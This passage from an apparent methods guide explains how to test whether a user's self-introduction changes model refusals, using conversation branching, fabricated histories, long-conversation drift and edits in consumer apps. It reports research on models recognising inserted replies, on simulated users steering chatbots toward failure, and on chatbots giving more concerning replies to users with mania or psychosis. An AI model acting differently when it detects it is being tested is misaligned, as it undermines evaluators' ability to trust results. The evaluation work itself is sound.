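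They also generated a fresh reply to the original message instead of reusing the existing one. They had chosen each conversation for its high-scoring reply, so comparing that reply with the calmer branch would have mixed regression to the mean with the effect of the rewrite. Experiments on refusals should likewise generate new replies in both branches.

Branching doesn't show how the model treats a locksmith who introduces herself at the start, because both copies already contain a request and an answer. The first answers estimate p00, but the procedure doesn't estimate p01. In the invented example, branching would show that the introduction lowers the refusal rate by 7 points, whether it lowered the rate on a cold request by 10 points, by 30, or not at all.

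### Genuine and fabricated histories

The experimenter can branch the conversation from an answer the model gave or write an answer for it. Writing the answers lets the experimenter assign them at random, as Yang and colleagues did in 3R-Bench.

However, a fabricated refusal may not resemble anything the model would have written. The model might usually offer the locksmith an alternative, explain why it is refusing, or ask why she needs to know. Each of these could change how her introduction comes across, and a stock refusal would leave them out.

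Li and colleagues found that a model's earlier replies can greatly affect its final answer. They took completed conversations and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", then sent the same user messages again and had the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points across models and tasks, but they rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 14.9 points, while the other four models improved.

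On the tasks scored as right or wrong, replacing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers might have changed without any replacement. When Li and colleagues ran 60 selected edits of single replies three times each, with the randomness setting at zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. An experimenter who edits a history therefore needs to rerun the unedited one too, to see how often the outcome changes without an edit.

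Changing the model's replies can also make the user's later messages stop making sense, because they may respond to a reply the experimenter has removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for the recorded user messages, since real users might have written something else after a different answer. The locksmith's script avoids most of this problem if her introduction doesn't refer to anything the model said.

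A model might also notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that tests with inserted replies could become less valid if models can recognize those replies and act on it. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier summary of this line of work by Africa, Souly and colleagues, reports that the ability is shallow, varies between models and datasets, and rarely appears in normal conversation. This is reassuring for now, though an odd history could influence a model even if the model doesn't comment on it.

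If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, the experimenter can use genuine responses and still assign the history at random. They send the request many times with no prior conversation, sort the responses into refusals and non-refusals, and then choose at random which kind to place in the history. If the model always refuses the request, the experimenter has to fabricate an acceptance.

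### Drift over a longer conversation

A user may also reveal who she is gradually, over dozens of messages about her shop, her customers and her tools. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated conversations in which the chatbot's replies became more concerning over time, and the rise was steeper for users with mania or psychosis than for those with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. But the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure, so the rise may reflect what they wrote in later messages as much as what the chatbot had learned about them.

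The experimenter can separate these by holding the request constant and varying how much conversation comes before it. They save copies of the locksmith's conversation after, say, two, ten and twenty messages, ask the lock question once in each copy, and then discard the copy. The original conversation continues without the question, so the measurements can't affect one another. A second conversation of the same length, in which the user discusses something impersonal, shows how much of the drift comes from length alone.

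A single reply can influence several later ones. In another experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first concerning reply in a conversation with a safer version and let both branches continue. Over the next five turns, replies in the safer branch were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale, with no clear sign that the difference was fading. An early refusal or acceptance might have a similarly lasting effect, so two conversations with the same locksmith could diverge because of one chance answer.

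A related method measures how much one fact affects the model's response later in the conversation. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark on everyday hazards, includes 60 pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier user message. In one pair, the user is about to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres. The user has earlier given the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request, the images and the model's earlier replies are the same in both versions.

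| Model | Went ahead when the risk was present | Went ahead when the earlier message removed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |

These figures measure whether a model supported the user's plan or warned her, not whether it refused. A van's height also bears more directly on safety than a user's profession does. But the figures show that one earlier statement can determine a later answer. In half of the pairs, the model's earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements. This is a sensible precaution when an edit changes a fact, because a more detailed reply might have repeated the original fact.

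### Branching in a consumer app

People mostly use chatbots through apps, which add things that an API test leaves out. Weilnhammer and colleagues list three of these as limitations of their results: the company's hidden instructions, additional safety software and memory of the user. An experimenter who wants to know what a user gets by explaining herself after a refusal may therefore have to test the app.

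An app doesn't usually let the experimenter copy or rewrite its record of the conversation. If users can edit a sent message and continue from there, that may be the only way to branch. The experimenter asks the lock question, sends the introduction after the first answer, asks the question again and records the result. They then go back, change the introduction to the neutral remark, and ask the question again.

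Information from before an edit may persist even when it no longer appears on the screen. The app may have saved the locksmith's profession to its memory when she first typed it, just as stored memories can connect separate sessions. Safety software might also keep a record of an earlier refusal that the experimenter can't inspect. Any such carryover into the neutral branch would probably make the effect of explaining look too small.

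Turning memory off helps if the app allows it. The experimenter can also run the neutral branch before the branch with the introduction, so that no stored profession affects the neutral answer. The app may still store the question from the neutral branch, which could influence its answer in the locksmith's branch.

To check whether any of an introduction remains after it is edited out, the experimenter can compare two sets of neutral branches. One set is made by replacing an introduction and the other by replacing a different neutral remark, so the visible conversation is the same in both. If the refusal rates differ by more than chance would explain, part of the introduction has survived the edit, and the experimenter should use separate accounts for the two branches. The first answers will then no longer be identical, so the study becomes an ordinary repeat control, which is less precise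 but prevents leaks between the branches.
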